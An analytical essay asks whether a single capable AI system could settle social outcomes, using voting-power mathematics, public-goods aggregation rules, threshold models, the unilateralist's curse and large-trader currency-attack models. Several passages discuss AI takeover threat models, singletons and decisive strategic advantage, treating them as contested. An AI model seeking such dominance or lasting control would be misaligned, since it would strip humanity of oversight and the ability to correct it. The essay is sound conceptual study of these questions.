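# Whether a single highly capable AI system can be a decisive actor in social outcomes

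## What it means for one actor to settle an outcome

Social outcomes differ in how far any one participant can change them. The price on a large wheat market depends on the orders of a great many buyers and sellers, so one buyer's absence for a day doesn't change it. At a dam, whoever controls the flood gates can decide how much water to release, and people downstream have no say. On 7 April 2025, intruders took over the controls of a dam at Bremanger, in western Norway, and opened a flood gate. It released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack (Adomaitis and Fouché, *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*, 2025).

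Much writing on AI risk resembles the dam case, with one very capable system on one side and humanity on the other. Most social scientists use models like the wheat market, in which there are many agents and none matters much alone. Some standard ways of reasoning about societies would fail for a single AI system if it could settle large outcomes. If it could not, arguments that start from one system with one plan rest on a mistaken assumption. It is also disputed whether advanced AI would be one agent or a great many. The terms "powerful", "pivotal" and "decisive" need to be defined first, because they mean different things.

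### Negligible, pivotal and decisive agents

An *aggregate outcome* is a result that many agents produce together, such as a price, an election result or a convention like driving on the right. An agent is *negligible* when the effect of its own action on that outcome shrinks to nothing as the group grows. If each of 100 buyers wants one sack of wheat, one buyer's absence cuts demand by 1 per cent. With a million buyers, it cuts demand by 0.0001 per cent.

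In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964), the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that one participant's influence may be tiny but can't be exactly zero while the number of participants is finite. He therefore modelled the traders as all the points on a line from 0 to 1. Total demand is then an integral, which stays the same when only one trader's demand changes. Aumann noted that some participants, such as General Motors, are too big to be anonymous. For markets that contain them, he suggested a mixed model with a continuum of small traders and a few individually significant ones. In a game model with one significant agent, that agent is called the *large player*. However, Pesendorfer and Levine show in *When are Agents Negligible?* that in games played over time, a huge finite group of small players and a continuum can reach radically different equilibria unless the players observe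 one another's actions with some noise.

An agent is *pivotal* if changing its action would change the outcome, given what the others actually do. Suppose a committee of five decides by simple majority. If the other four members split two to two, the fifth member's vote decides the outcome, so she is pivotal. If they split three to one or vote unanimously, her vote makes no difference. The other four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are even splits, so she is pivotal in 6 of the 16 cases.

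Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, treat influence as a matter of degree. A player has influence if her actions can change the probability of an outcome, and she is pivotal if the change exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the other four members vote by tossing fair coins. The motion then passes with probability 11/16 if she votes yes and 5/16 if she votes no, so her influence is 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. That is substantial, but in the other 62.5 per cent of cases the result is the same however she votes.

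A *decisive actor* is an agent whose action settles the outcome across the whole plausible range of what the others might do. If the fifth member has five votes and the others have one each, she wins in all 16 cases. If she has only three votes, she needs at least one colleague to side with her to reach a majority of four out of seven. Her vote then changes the result in 14 of the 16 cases, all except the two where the other four vote the same way. Whether she is decisive depends on whether unanimity among those four is a serious possibility. She is decisive for practical purposes if they loathe one another, but not if they can meet beforehand and agree on how to vote. Much of the disagreement about a dominant AI system is similarly about whether the rest of humanity could act together against it.

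In Aumann's model, a coalition of traders is "effective" for an allocation if it can guarantee each of its members their share without help from outsiders. As decisiveness requires, this guarantee holds whatever everyone else does, but it covers only what the members end up with, not the state of the whole market.

### How the aggregation rule fixes who matters

The wheat buyer and the intruder at the dam gate differ both in size and in the *aggregation rule* they act under, which turns individual actions into the outcome. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point about aggregation in 1983 for public goods, which everyone in a community can use whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer's counterexample was a circular island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds the stretch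 of dyke on their own land. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four owners, where the whole island floods if one builds low, however high the other three have built.

Under the *weakest-link* rule, only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this rule as $X = \min_i x_i$, where $X$ is the amount available to everybody and $x_i$ is what individual $i$ contributes. The opposite is the *best-shot* rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, uses a city under attack to illustrate both rules and a third, in which contributions add up. The city's defence may depend on the total work put into one wall, the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, where there are several walls, the height of the highest one.

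*Global Public Goods* (Sandler, 2023) adds a *threshold* rule to these, under which benefits begin only once the total passes a set amount. Its example of the threshold rule is an early-warning system for tsunamis, and its example of the best-shot rule is diverting a comet.

This example applies all four rules to the same set of contributions. Ann gives 1 unit, Ben 3, Cara 4, Dev 5 and Eva 9, and the threshold requires a total above 15.

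| Rule | Outcome | Ann goes from 1 to 3 | Ann goes from 1 to 0 | Eva goes from 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 22 | 24 | 21 | 14 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Threshold (total above 15) | reached | reached | reached | missed |

Eva gives nine times as much as Ann, but under the weakest-link rule she can cut her contribution by eight units without changing the outcome. Ann, the smallest contributor, can triple the outcome by adding two units. Under the best-shot rule, their positions reverse. Under the threshold rule, who matters depends on the threshold, even when contributions stay the same. At a threshold of 15, Eva is the only one whose withdrawal would make the project fail. At 12, no single withdrawal would. At 20, the withdrawal of anyone except Ann would.

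The rule also determines whether an agent can be decisive in securing a good outcome or in preventing one. Under the weakest-link rule, each of the five can force the outcome to zero by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but none can secure a good outcome alone. Under the best-shot rule, anyone able to supply enough can secure the outcome alone, and nobody can block it. So anyone who calls an actor decisive should say for which outcome. Sandler's example of a weakest-link good is the integrity of a global network. An actor able to break one part of the network can spoil it for everyone, but this doesn't give the actor any ability to make the network work.

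Real cases often fall between these types. Hirshleifer's correction gives a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Equal weights of 1 give the sum, while a weight of 1 on the smallest contribution and 0 on the rest gives the weakest link. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 0 and 0, the five contributions above come to 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5. Ann's one unit then adds as much to the total as Cara's four, and Eva's nine add nothing.

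The table makes a large simplification by assuming that when one person changes their effort, the other four don't change theirs. In practice they adjust. In Varian's two-agent model under the sum rule, each agent has a target for total effort and adds whatever is needed to reach it after counting the other's contribution. The agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost has the higher target and ends up providing all the effort. If the other agent contributes one unit, the first cuts back by one, and the total stays the same. Sandler describes a milder form of this among countries, where extra effort by one partly crowds out the efforts of others. An agent can thus be pivotal when the others' efforts are held fixed, but lose that influence once they respond.

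Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, each agent matches the lowest effort among the others, up to its own target, because building higher than the lowest neighbour adds no protection. One agent who builds low therefore leads the rest to do less. Hirshleifer still expected the islanders of Anarchia to settle on high dykes. *Flooding and the weak link game* reports that people in experiments usually reach a worse outcome, because each expects someone else to build low.

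The "plausible range" in the definition of a decisive actor should include how others respond to the agent, so it is not enough to check what the agent could do if no one responded.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The largest outcome one actor could settle is how the whole world is run. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Among other powers, such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

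"Agency" here has a very broad meaning. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans would qualify. Even a moral code could qualify. If its followers favour one another, and enough people adopt it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour at the level of world society. All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

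A world can therefore be a singleton without containing any decisive actor in the ordinary sense. Under the moral code, each follower might have negligible influence. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. If that trend continues, it supports the prediction of a world federation at least as well as that of a ruling machine.

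A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. It is one route to a singleton. Bostrom describes an agency that gains such a lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology and then uses it to keep others from catching up. But the holder might decline to use its advantage, and a singleton could also arise through treaties without anyone ever being in the lead. Whether an AI system could gain such a lead is a separate, contested question.

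### One event, lasting control and sole power

Writers on powerful AI often conflate three claims: that a system could settle the outcome of one event, that it could hold lasting control, and that it would be the only powerful agent. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

The Bremanger intruders settled an event when they chose to open the gate, which sent about 7.2 million litres of water down the valley. They kept control for four hours and were never the strongest party, since they faced a state with a security service and allies. Nobody was hurt, and the loss of the gate was temporary. If the harm had been irreversible, four hours of control might have been enough to cause it, so settling a single event can matter a great deal even without lasting control.

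Lasting control requires much more. The holder has to keep defeating other actors' responses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom allows that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies become good enough to prevent internal challenges. He also lists the usual checks that a bad singleton would escape: rival states overtaking or invading a failing one, emigration, and better examples abroad. Yet such control need not extend to daily life. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and remain almost undetectable. Wheat prices under it could still be aggregate outcomes that no single buyer moves.

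Being the only powerful agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for being decisive. Eva is by far the largest contributor of the five, but under the weakest-link rule she cannot raise the outcome at all. The committee member with three votes has more votes than anyone else, but four colleagues acting together can outvote her. Two operators who each control a gate above the same valley are both decisive, because either can flood it.

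The claims therefore need different evidence. A demonstration that an AI system can break into a control system is relevant to claims about single events, but it is weak evidence that the AI could keep control once people noticed and began to respond.

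## Mathematical results on when one agent matters in a large group

The fifth committee member was pivotal in 6 of 16 cases, and the same count can be done for a group of any size. One person's influence shrinks as the group grows, but how fast depends heavily on the assumptions made about everyone else.

### One vote among a million

Suppose $N$ other people vote, where $N$ is even, and each of them tosses a fair coin. They can vote in $2^N$ equally likely ways. The number of exact ties among these is $\binom{N}{N/2}$, the number of ways to choose which half votes yes. The chance that one further voter is pivotal is therefore

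$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{1}{2^N}\binom{N}{N/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}.$$

The approximation uses Stirling's formula, $N! \approx \sqrt{2\pi N}\,(N/e)^N$. When it is substituted for each factorial in $N!/((N/2)!)^2$, the large powers cancel against $2^N$, and only the square root remains. For four voters, the approximation gives 0.40, close to the exact 0.375. For a million, it gives 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250.

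That chance is small, but it is 800 times larger than one in a million, and quadrupling the electorate only halves it. It falls so slowly because coin tosses nearly cancel out. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the sum is the margin of victory. For $N$ independent tosses, the margin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, which is only 1,000 votes in an electorate of a million, so under this model every large election would be extremely close.

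*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) points out that large elections usually have much wider margins than the coin-toss model predicts. For a million voters, the model's typical margin is about 0.1 of a percentage point. The paper also reports that, of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, about 500 ended within 1,000 votes and none ended in a tie. If 100,000 people had voted by coin toss in each election, nearly all 20,000 would have ended within 1,000 votes.

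The coin-toss model wrongly assumes that the electorate leans neither way. A more realistic model has each person vote yes with probability $p$ and treats $p$ as uncertain. For a tie, $p$ has to fall within a band around one half whose width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The votes then have to balance exactly, and the probability of that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Multiplying the two gives a probability of a tie that falls as $1/N$. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give this probability as $f(0.5)/N$, where $f(0.5)$ is the probability density of the yes share at an even split.

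If every lean from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the exact chance of a tie is $1/(N+1)$. That is too low for a contested election, where both sides usually get a substantial share. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* includes an example in which the lean is centred on 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The density at an even split is then about 8, so a voter among a million has about 8 chances in a million of being pivotal, a hundredth of the coin-toss figure.

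If it were certain that each voter had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the probability of a tie among a million voters would be about $10^{-90}$. A single vote therefore has a realistic chance of mattering only because nobody knows the electorate's lean exactly. Gelman and colleagues tested the two models on American and European elections and found that the chance of a pivotal vote was roughly proportional to $1/N$, and that the coin-toss model overestimated how often large electorates produce close results.

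### A bloc that votes together

In 1946 the geneticist Lionel Penrose studied what happens when a group votes as a bloc while everybody else votes at random. The bloc decides the result whenever it is larger than the other voters' margin. If a million other voters toss coins, their margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so a bloc of 1,000 decides about 68 per cent of elections and a bloc of 2,000 decides about 95 per cent.

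In an electorate of one million where everyone else votes by coin toss, a united bloc of 1,000 voters decides about 68 per cent of elections. It also ends up on the winning side in half of the rest, so it wins about 84 per cent of the time. In a larger electorate, a smaller fraction has the same influence. Among 100 million coin-tossers, the standard deviation of the margin is 10,000 votes, so a bloc of 10,000, or one voter in ten thousand, would also decide about 68 per cent of elections.

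The members gain this power partly by reducing other voters' power. Suppose the 1,000 members first vote among themselves and then all support whichever side won. A member is pivotal inside the bloc about 2.5 per cent of the time, and the bloc decides the election 68 per cent of the time, so her overall chance of being pivotal is about 1.7 per cent, some 22 times what it would be if everyone voted separately. An outsider can now be pivotal only if the other outsiders exactly offset the bloc, so her chance drops from 0.08 to 0.05 per cent. Because most voters are outsiders, the average across the whole electorate also drops to about 0.05 per cent. Gelman and Katz prove more generally that under coin-toss voting, no system of coalitions, however complicated, gives voters a higher average chance of being pivotal than a simple popular vote.

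Penrose's result depends on the other million votes cancelling out. If they lean 51 to 49, their expected margin is 510,000 minus 490,000, or 20,000 votes, and the standard deviation is still about 1,000. A bloc of 2,000 that opposes the majority could win only if the margin fell 18 standard deviations below its expected value, which effectively never happens.

The table shows how often blocs of different sizes decide the result when a million others vote. In the last column, the others' lean is centred on 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points.

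| Size of the bloc | Others toss fair coins | Others lean 51 to 49 | Others' lean is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | practically never | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 95% | practically never | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | practically always | 50% | 16% |
| 100,000 | practically always | practically always | 68% |

If the group's overall lean is uncertain, a bloc must be a tenth the size of the rest of the group to have a 68 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. In Penrose's model, a bloc only a thousandth the size of the rest has the same chance. His result applies where people's choices are close to independent and evenly balanced. It is a poor guide where a common cause, such as a recession or a scandal, pushes most of them the same way.

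### One large voter in an ocean of small ones

When the large voter holds a substantial share of all votes, as a major shareholder might, its power isn't proportional to its share. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, four voters have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, and a majority needs 15. Any two of the first three can win together, so the voter with 12 has no more power than the voter with 6. The voter with 2 has none, because those votes never turn a losing side into a winning one.

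In *Values of Large Games II*, the mathematician John Milnor and the economist Lloyd Shapley analysed voting with a few major players and an "ocean" of individually insignificant voters. They measured each voter's influence by the *Shapley value*. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which that voter's arrival gives the coalition a majority.

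Let one large voter hold a share $w$ of all votes, with $w$ no greater than one half, and let the ocean hold the remaining $1-w$. When the large voter joins, some fraction $t$ of the ocean has already joined, and $t$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coalition then has $t(1-w)$ of the votes. The large voter tips it if that amount is below one half, but adding $w$ brings it to at least one half. This happens when

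$$\frac{\tfrac12 - w}{1-w} \;\le\; t \;<\; \frac{\tfrac12}{1-w}.$$

The length of this interval is the large voter's power:

$$\frac{\tfrac12}{1-w} - \frac{\tfrac12 - w}{1-w} = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

A voter with 10 per cent of the votes has about 11 per cent of the power, which is almost proportional. A voter with 20 per cent of the votes has 25 per cent of the power, one with a third has half, and one with 40 per cent has two thirds. The formula gives 100 per cent of the power to a voter with half the votes.

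Finite groups quickly approach the idealised continuous ocean as they grow. If one voter holds 10 votes and 20 others hold one each, the large voter tips the coalition in 10 of its 21 possible positions in the joining order, or 47.6 per cent. With 100 votes against 200 single voters, the figure is 49.8 per cent. *Values of Large Games, I* proves the general result that as a block of votes breaks up into ever smaller fragments, the power of the remaining players converges to a limit.

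The Shapley value assumes that the large voter is equally likely to join at any point. A voter with a third of the votes tips the coalition only if between a quarter and three quarters of the ocean has already joined. If it always joins first or always joins last, its power by this measure is zero. If it can choose to join when about half the ocean has committed, it tips the coalition every time. Hart's *Values of Mixed Games* shows that games combining an ocean with individually significant players generally have infinitely many values, which correspond to different ways of placing those players within the ocean. The formula $w/(1-w)$ gives the value for one particular placement, in which nobody controls the timing.

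The same formula can also be interpreted without a queue. Suppose that all voters vote at once and that the share of the ocean voting yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The large voter is then pivotal over the same interval. The Shapley value therefore corresponds to complete ignorance about which way the ocean leans, while Penrose's calculation corresponds to certainty that it is evenly balanced. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2009), in *A Stochastic Synopsis of Binary Voting Rules*, explain that Penrose's probability model makes all combinations of votes equally likely, while Shapley's implies that people's votes are correlated. A voter with a third of the votes decides half of all elections under Shapley's model and practically all of them under Penrose's.

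A rival of the same size also changes the result. Suppose two large voters hold a third of the votes each and the ocean holds the last third. The same calculation over possible orders gives each large voter a quarter of the power, less than its share of the votes, and gives the ocean half. The first large voter has as many votes as before but half the power, because in many orders the rival now casts the deciding vote or the small voters choose between the two. Estimates of what a dominant actor could do therefore depend on whether it has a competitor, and the same is true in economies with a few very large firms.

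### A limit on how many agents can be influential

In all these models, more power for some voters means less for others. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky generalize this into a limit on how many people can be influential at once. The limit depends on actions being noisy, meaning that a person's choice doesn't fully determine the signal that enters the aggregation rule.

Without noise there is no such limit. If all the owners on Hirshleifer's weakest-link island are certain to build high, each of them is pivotal, however many there are. But suppose each stretch of dyke has a 1 per cent chance of failing however carefully its owner builds. With 10 owners, the other nine stretches all hold 91 per cent of the time, so each owner's care still matters a great deal. With 1,000 owners, the other 999 all hold only about once in 23,000 times, so one owner's care has almost no effect because some other stretch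 will nearly always fail.

The general limit is simplest when signals behave like fair coin tosses. A voter's influence then equals twice her chance of being on the winning side, minus one. In the committee of five, a member is on the winning side with probability 11/16, so her influence is 6/16. Letting the larger side win puts the most people on the winning side, so majority rule gives the highest possible average influence, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi K)}$ for a group of $K$.

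Now suppose that $K$ people within a much larger group each have an influence of at least $\delta$. Hold everyone else's signals fixed at whatever they happen to be. What remains is a rule for $K$ people, whose average influence can't be higher than it would be under majority rule. So $\delta$ is at most about $\sqrt{2/(\pi K)}$, and rearranging gives

$$K \le \frac{2}{\pi\delta^2}.$$

This expression doesn't depend on the size of the whole group. At most about 64 people can each have an influence of 10 per cent, whether they live in a town or in a country of a billion. For an influence of 1 per cent, the limit is about 6,400. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky prove that a limit independent of group size holds for any set of signals, and that no rule can have more influential players than majority rule.

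This result restricts how many people can be influential, but not how influential one of them can be. A rule that follows one person's signal and ignores all the others gives that person an influence of 100 per cent. Under fair coin-toss signals, however, two people can't each have an influence of more than 50 per cent over the same outcome. This is consistent with the example of two operators who each control a gate above the same valley, where either can force a flood but neither can guarantee that the valley stays dry. If both toss a coin, each has an influence of exactly 50 per cent, because half the time the other operator has already opened a gate.

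In *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, Haggstrom, Kalai and Mossel (2004) extend the weak law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many random quantities tends to settle near its expected value, to weighted majority votes in which every voter's effect is small. They also show that this result doesn't hold for any voting rule that isn't based on weighted majority. A group's predictability therefore depends on how it combines its members' actions as well as on whether any individual is powerful.

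Their measure of a voter's "effect" is a version of the correlation between her vote and the outcome. The voting-power measure of Gelman and colleagues counts only what happens when one vote changes and all the others stay the same. The two measures can give very different values. If a thousand people always vote alike, one person's vote can predict the result well even though changing that vote alone would not alter the result. The same distinction applies to copies of one AI model.

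### Pivotal by position

The voting models assume that people decide separately, but in many social situations people watch one another first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this with a crowd in which each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot even if nobody else does.

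Granovetter's main example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and the riot grows one person at a time until it includes all 100.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the riot no longer spreads. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

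The person with threshold 1 has no special skill, authority or strength, and is pivotal only because they fill the gap between the first rioter and the rest. Everyone else in the chain has some influence of the same kind. If the person with threshold 50 moves to 51, for example, the riot stops at 50 people. A second person with the same threshold is enough to remove this influence. If two people have a threshold of 1 and the rest run without a gap from 2 to 98, either of the two can move to 2 and all 100 people still riot.

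More generally, let $F(x)$ be the proportion of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r(t)$ be the proportion rioting at time $t$. Everybody whose threshold has been reached joins next, so

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)],$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. A small change in the distribution of thresholds can move this stopping point a long way. Granovetter tries a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the curve increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is the same throughout.

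It is therefore hard to pick out the pivotal person in advance. Granovetter also considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. In 37 per cent of such crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. In another 14 per cent, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot stops at one person. Just over half the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although the city's overall distribution would predict that everyone riots. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisit the model and stress that a group's average interest in taking part can be a misleading guide to whether it will act. A group with a strong interest in acting together may wait for someone to start, while a less interested group with evenly spread thresholds mobilises completely.

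Friendships make the result even less predictable. Granovetter supposes that people give a friend's behaviour twice as much weight as a stranger's. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent wouldn't normally join if 48 of 100 people were rioting. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted proportion is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so the person joins. Granovetter simulated such friendships in the crowd that had produced a riot of 100, and for most of the settings tried, the most common result was a single rioter. The crowd with the gap at threshold 1 was much more stable and rarely produced more than five to ten rioters.

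These results are about a model, and real people don't have fixed, observable thresholds. But the model does show that a large effect is weak evidence of a powerful cause. An observer looking back at a riot could easily attribute it to the abilities of the person who completed the chain, even though the same person with the same abilities would have had no effect in a slightly different crowd.

### When any one agent can trigger the outcome

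In Granovetter's crowd, one person's act leads to a riot only if others follow, whereas under a best-shot rule one agent can produce the outcome alone. Suppose that each of 100 laboratories could release a dangerous organism, and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to do so. The chance that none of them does is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is about 63 per cent.

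The general formula, for $N$ independent agents who each act with probability $p$, is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

One careful agent can do little to lower this risk. If one of the 100 laboratories eliminates its own chance of releasing the organism, the overall risk falls only from 63.4 to 63.0 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, every laboratory would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.01 per cent.

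*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that one agent can impose a harmful action on a group even when every agent means well. In the model, everyone wants to take an action only if it is good for the world, but nobody knows its true value. Each person estimates that value with a random, unbiased error and acts if the estimate is positive. The action happens too often because one person with a positive estimate is enough to make it happen.

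If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the action is −1, so that it is harmful, a single agent wrongly judges it to be beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four agents and about 58 per cent with five. Auctions have a similar problem, called the "winner's curse". *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with the point that the winning bidder may have paid too much. The winner is the bidder with the highest estimate, which is likely to be an overestimate.

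Bostrom and colleagues describe the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one historical case. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, and many people could have brought them in. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin didn't need more power than anyone else to cause this. He only had to view rabbits more favourably than others did and be able to import them without anyone's agreement.

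The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one agent can block something. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member with the lowest opinion of it determines whether it passes. Even if all five cared only about the common good, they would block too many good resolutions.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should become less willing to act alone. They could pool information or defer to the group's judgement. An agent who can't communicate with the others can still reason that its decision matters only if all of them have declined, which is a sign that its estimate is too high. In one version of the model, where both the true value and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents,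 or above 1 when there are four.

This remedy requires an agent to recognise the situation and know roughly how many others could act. It would also stop some good actions. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that lone initiative has usually been beneficial, and cites the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. In the model, having many people who could take a beneficial action helps, because somebody will probably take it even if several are too cautious. How much harm the curse does therefore depends on how many of the available actions are bad and how bad they are. One irreversible catastrophe could outweigh a long record of useful initiatives, and a historical average is little help in estimating the chance of an unprecedented event.

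## Game models of one large player among many small ones

Economists use game models with one large player and many individually negligible ones to study situations where the small players respond to the large one, as when small traders in a financial market change their plans because of a big trader. In Penrose's model, by contrast, the bloc gets its power from voters who take no notice of it. In the game models, the small players' reaction often affects the outcome more than the large player's own weight does.

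### One large trader in a currency attack

A country that pegs its currency promises to keep the exchange rate fixed, and its central bank spends foreign reserves to do so. Speculators who expect the peg to fail borrow the currency, sell it for dollars and hope to repay the loan more cheaply after a devaluation. If they sell enough, the bank abandons the peg. At the height of the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and the financier George Soros quarrelled in public over the role of large traders in speculative attacks on currencies. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models how a single large trader affects such an attack.

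In the model, speculators together can sell 1 unit of the currency. One large trader controls a share $L$, and a continuum of small traders controls the remaining $1-L$. Attacking costs $t$ per unit sold, mainly interest on the borrowed currency. A successful attack brings in 1 per unit, for a profit of $1-t$, while a failed one loses $t$. Staying out earns nothing.

The strength of the economy is a number $\theta$, and the peg falls if the amount sold is at least $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0 or below, the peg falls without any attack, and if $\theta$ is above 1, the peg survives even if everyone attacks. In between, the outcome depends on how many traders attack, so each has to guess what the others will do.

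Each trader has a private estimate of $\theta$ with a random error, and doesn't know the others' estimates. Corsetti and colleagues prove that the game then has only one equilibrium, in which each trader attacks if their estimate is below a cutoff. The *critical state* is the strongest economy whose peg still falls. The results below assume that everyone's errors are very small.

Suppose first that there are only small traders. A trader whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff $c$ is indifferent between attacking and staying out, so she must think that the attack will succeed with probability $t$. It succeeds if the true state is at or below the critical state $\theta^*$. Since her estimate is the true state plus an error, this means that

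$$P(\text{error} \ge c-\theta^*) = t.$$

Now suppose that the economy is exactly at the critical state. A trader stays out if $\theta^*$ plus her error is above $c$, which also has probability $t$. A share $1-t$ of the traders therefore attacks. At the critical state, the amount sold is only just enough to break the peg, so

$$\theta^* = 1-t.$$

If attacking costs 0.4, the critical state is 0.6. An economy at 0.7 would lose its peg if all the traders attacked together, but it keeps the peg because none of them can count on the others to attack.

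Next, add a large trader whose information is much better than everyone else's. He can tell almost exactly when his participation would break the peg, and he attacks whenever it would. A small trader at the cutoff still needs a probability $t$ of success, so a share $1-t$ of the small traders attacks at the critical state, as before. The large trader adds his whole share:

$$\theta^* = L+(1-L)(1-t) = 1-t+Lt.$$

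With $t=0.4$ and $L=0.5$, the critical state rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The large trader's 0.5 isn't enough to break the peg of an economy at 0.7, and almost no small traders would join him if they kept their old cutoff of about 0.6. The peg falls because the small traders now expect him to attack and are willing to attack stronger economies themselves. Corsetti and colleagues conclude that a large trader raises the risk of a crisis mainly by making the small traders more willing to attack.

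The effect is much weaker if the large trader's information is far worse than everyone else's. By the same reasoning about cutoffs, he attacks at the critical state with probability $1-t$, or 0.6. Near the critical state, an attack succeeds only if the economy is weak enough and he joins in. A small trader is therefore indifferent when the probability that the economy is weak enough is $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds. At the critical state, two thirds of the small traders stay out and one third attack, so the critical state is $0.5+0.5\times\tfrac13$, or 0.67.

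This calculation applies only if the large trader's share is greater than $t$. A badly informed large trader with a smaller share doesn't change the critical state. The table gives the critical state for an attack cost of 0.4.

| Large trader's share | Much better informed than the rest | Much worse informed than the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
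| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When $L=1$, only one trader remains, so the condition about how many traders must attack together disappears and he faces an ordinary individual decision. He can break the peg only if the economy's strength, $\theta$, is at most 1, so he attacks if he thinks the probability of that is at least $t$. To predict what will happen, one needs to know what he wants and believes, but not how other traders will behave.

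A trader can be decisive with a share $L$ well below 1. He can force a collapse by attacking whenever $\theta$ is at most $L$. He can prevent one by staying out whenever $\theta$ is above $1-L$, because the others can't sell enough without him. With a share of 0.7, he can do both when $\theta$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, so he decides the outcome in that range. With a share of 0.5, he can't do both at any value of $\theta$. He still has a large effect when $\theta$ is between 0.6 and 0.8, but only through what the small traders expect.

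These results depend on the errors in traders' private estimates being small. With larger errors, a large trader can make some collapses less likely, because he may misjudge the economy and stay out when the others need him. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (2002), in *The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises*, also analyse a version in which everyone sees the same public estimate. If that estimate is nearly exact, an attack is certain only when $\theta$ is below $L$, where the large trader can succeed alone. Between $L$ and 1, a general attack and no attack are both possible equilibria, and his presence does not affect which occurs. The claim that he makes others bolder therefore depends on traders having slightly different information.

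### Moving first in public

So far, all the traders have chosen at the same time. Corsetti and colleagues then let traders choose when to act and see what others have already done. Small traders lose nothing by waiting and may learn from the large trader's move. The large trader moves first because he has nothing to learn from traders who are waiting, and he gains by letting them see him attack.

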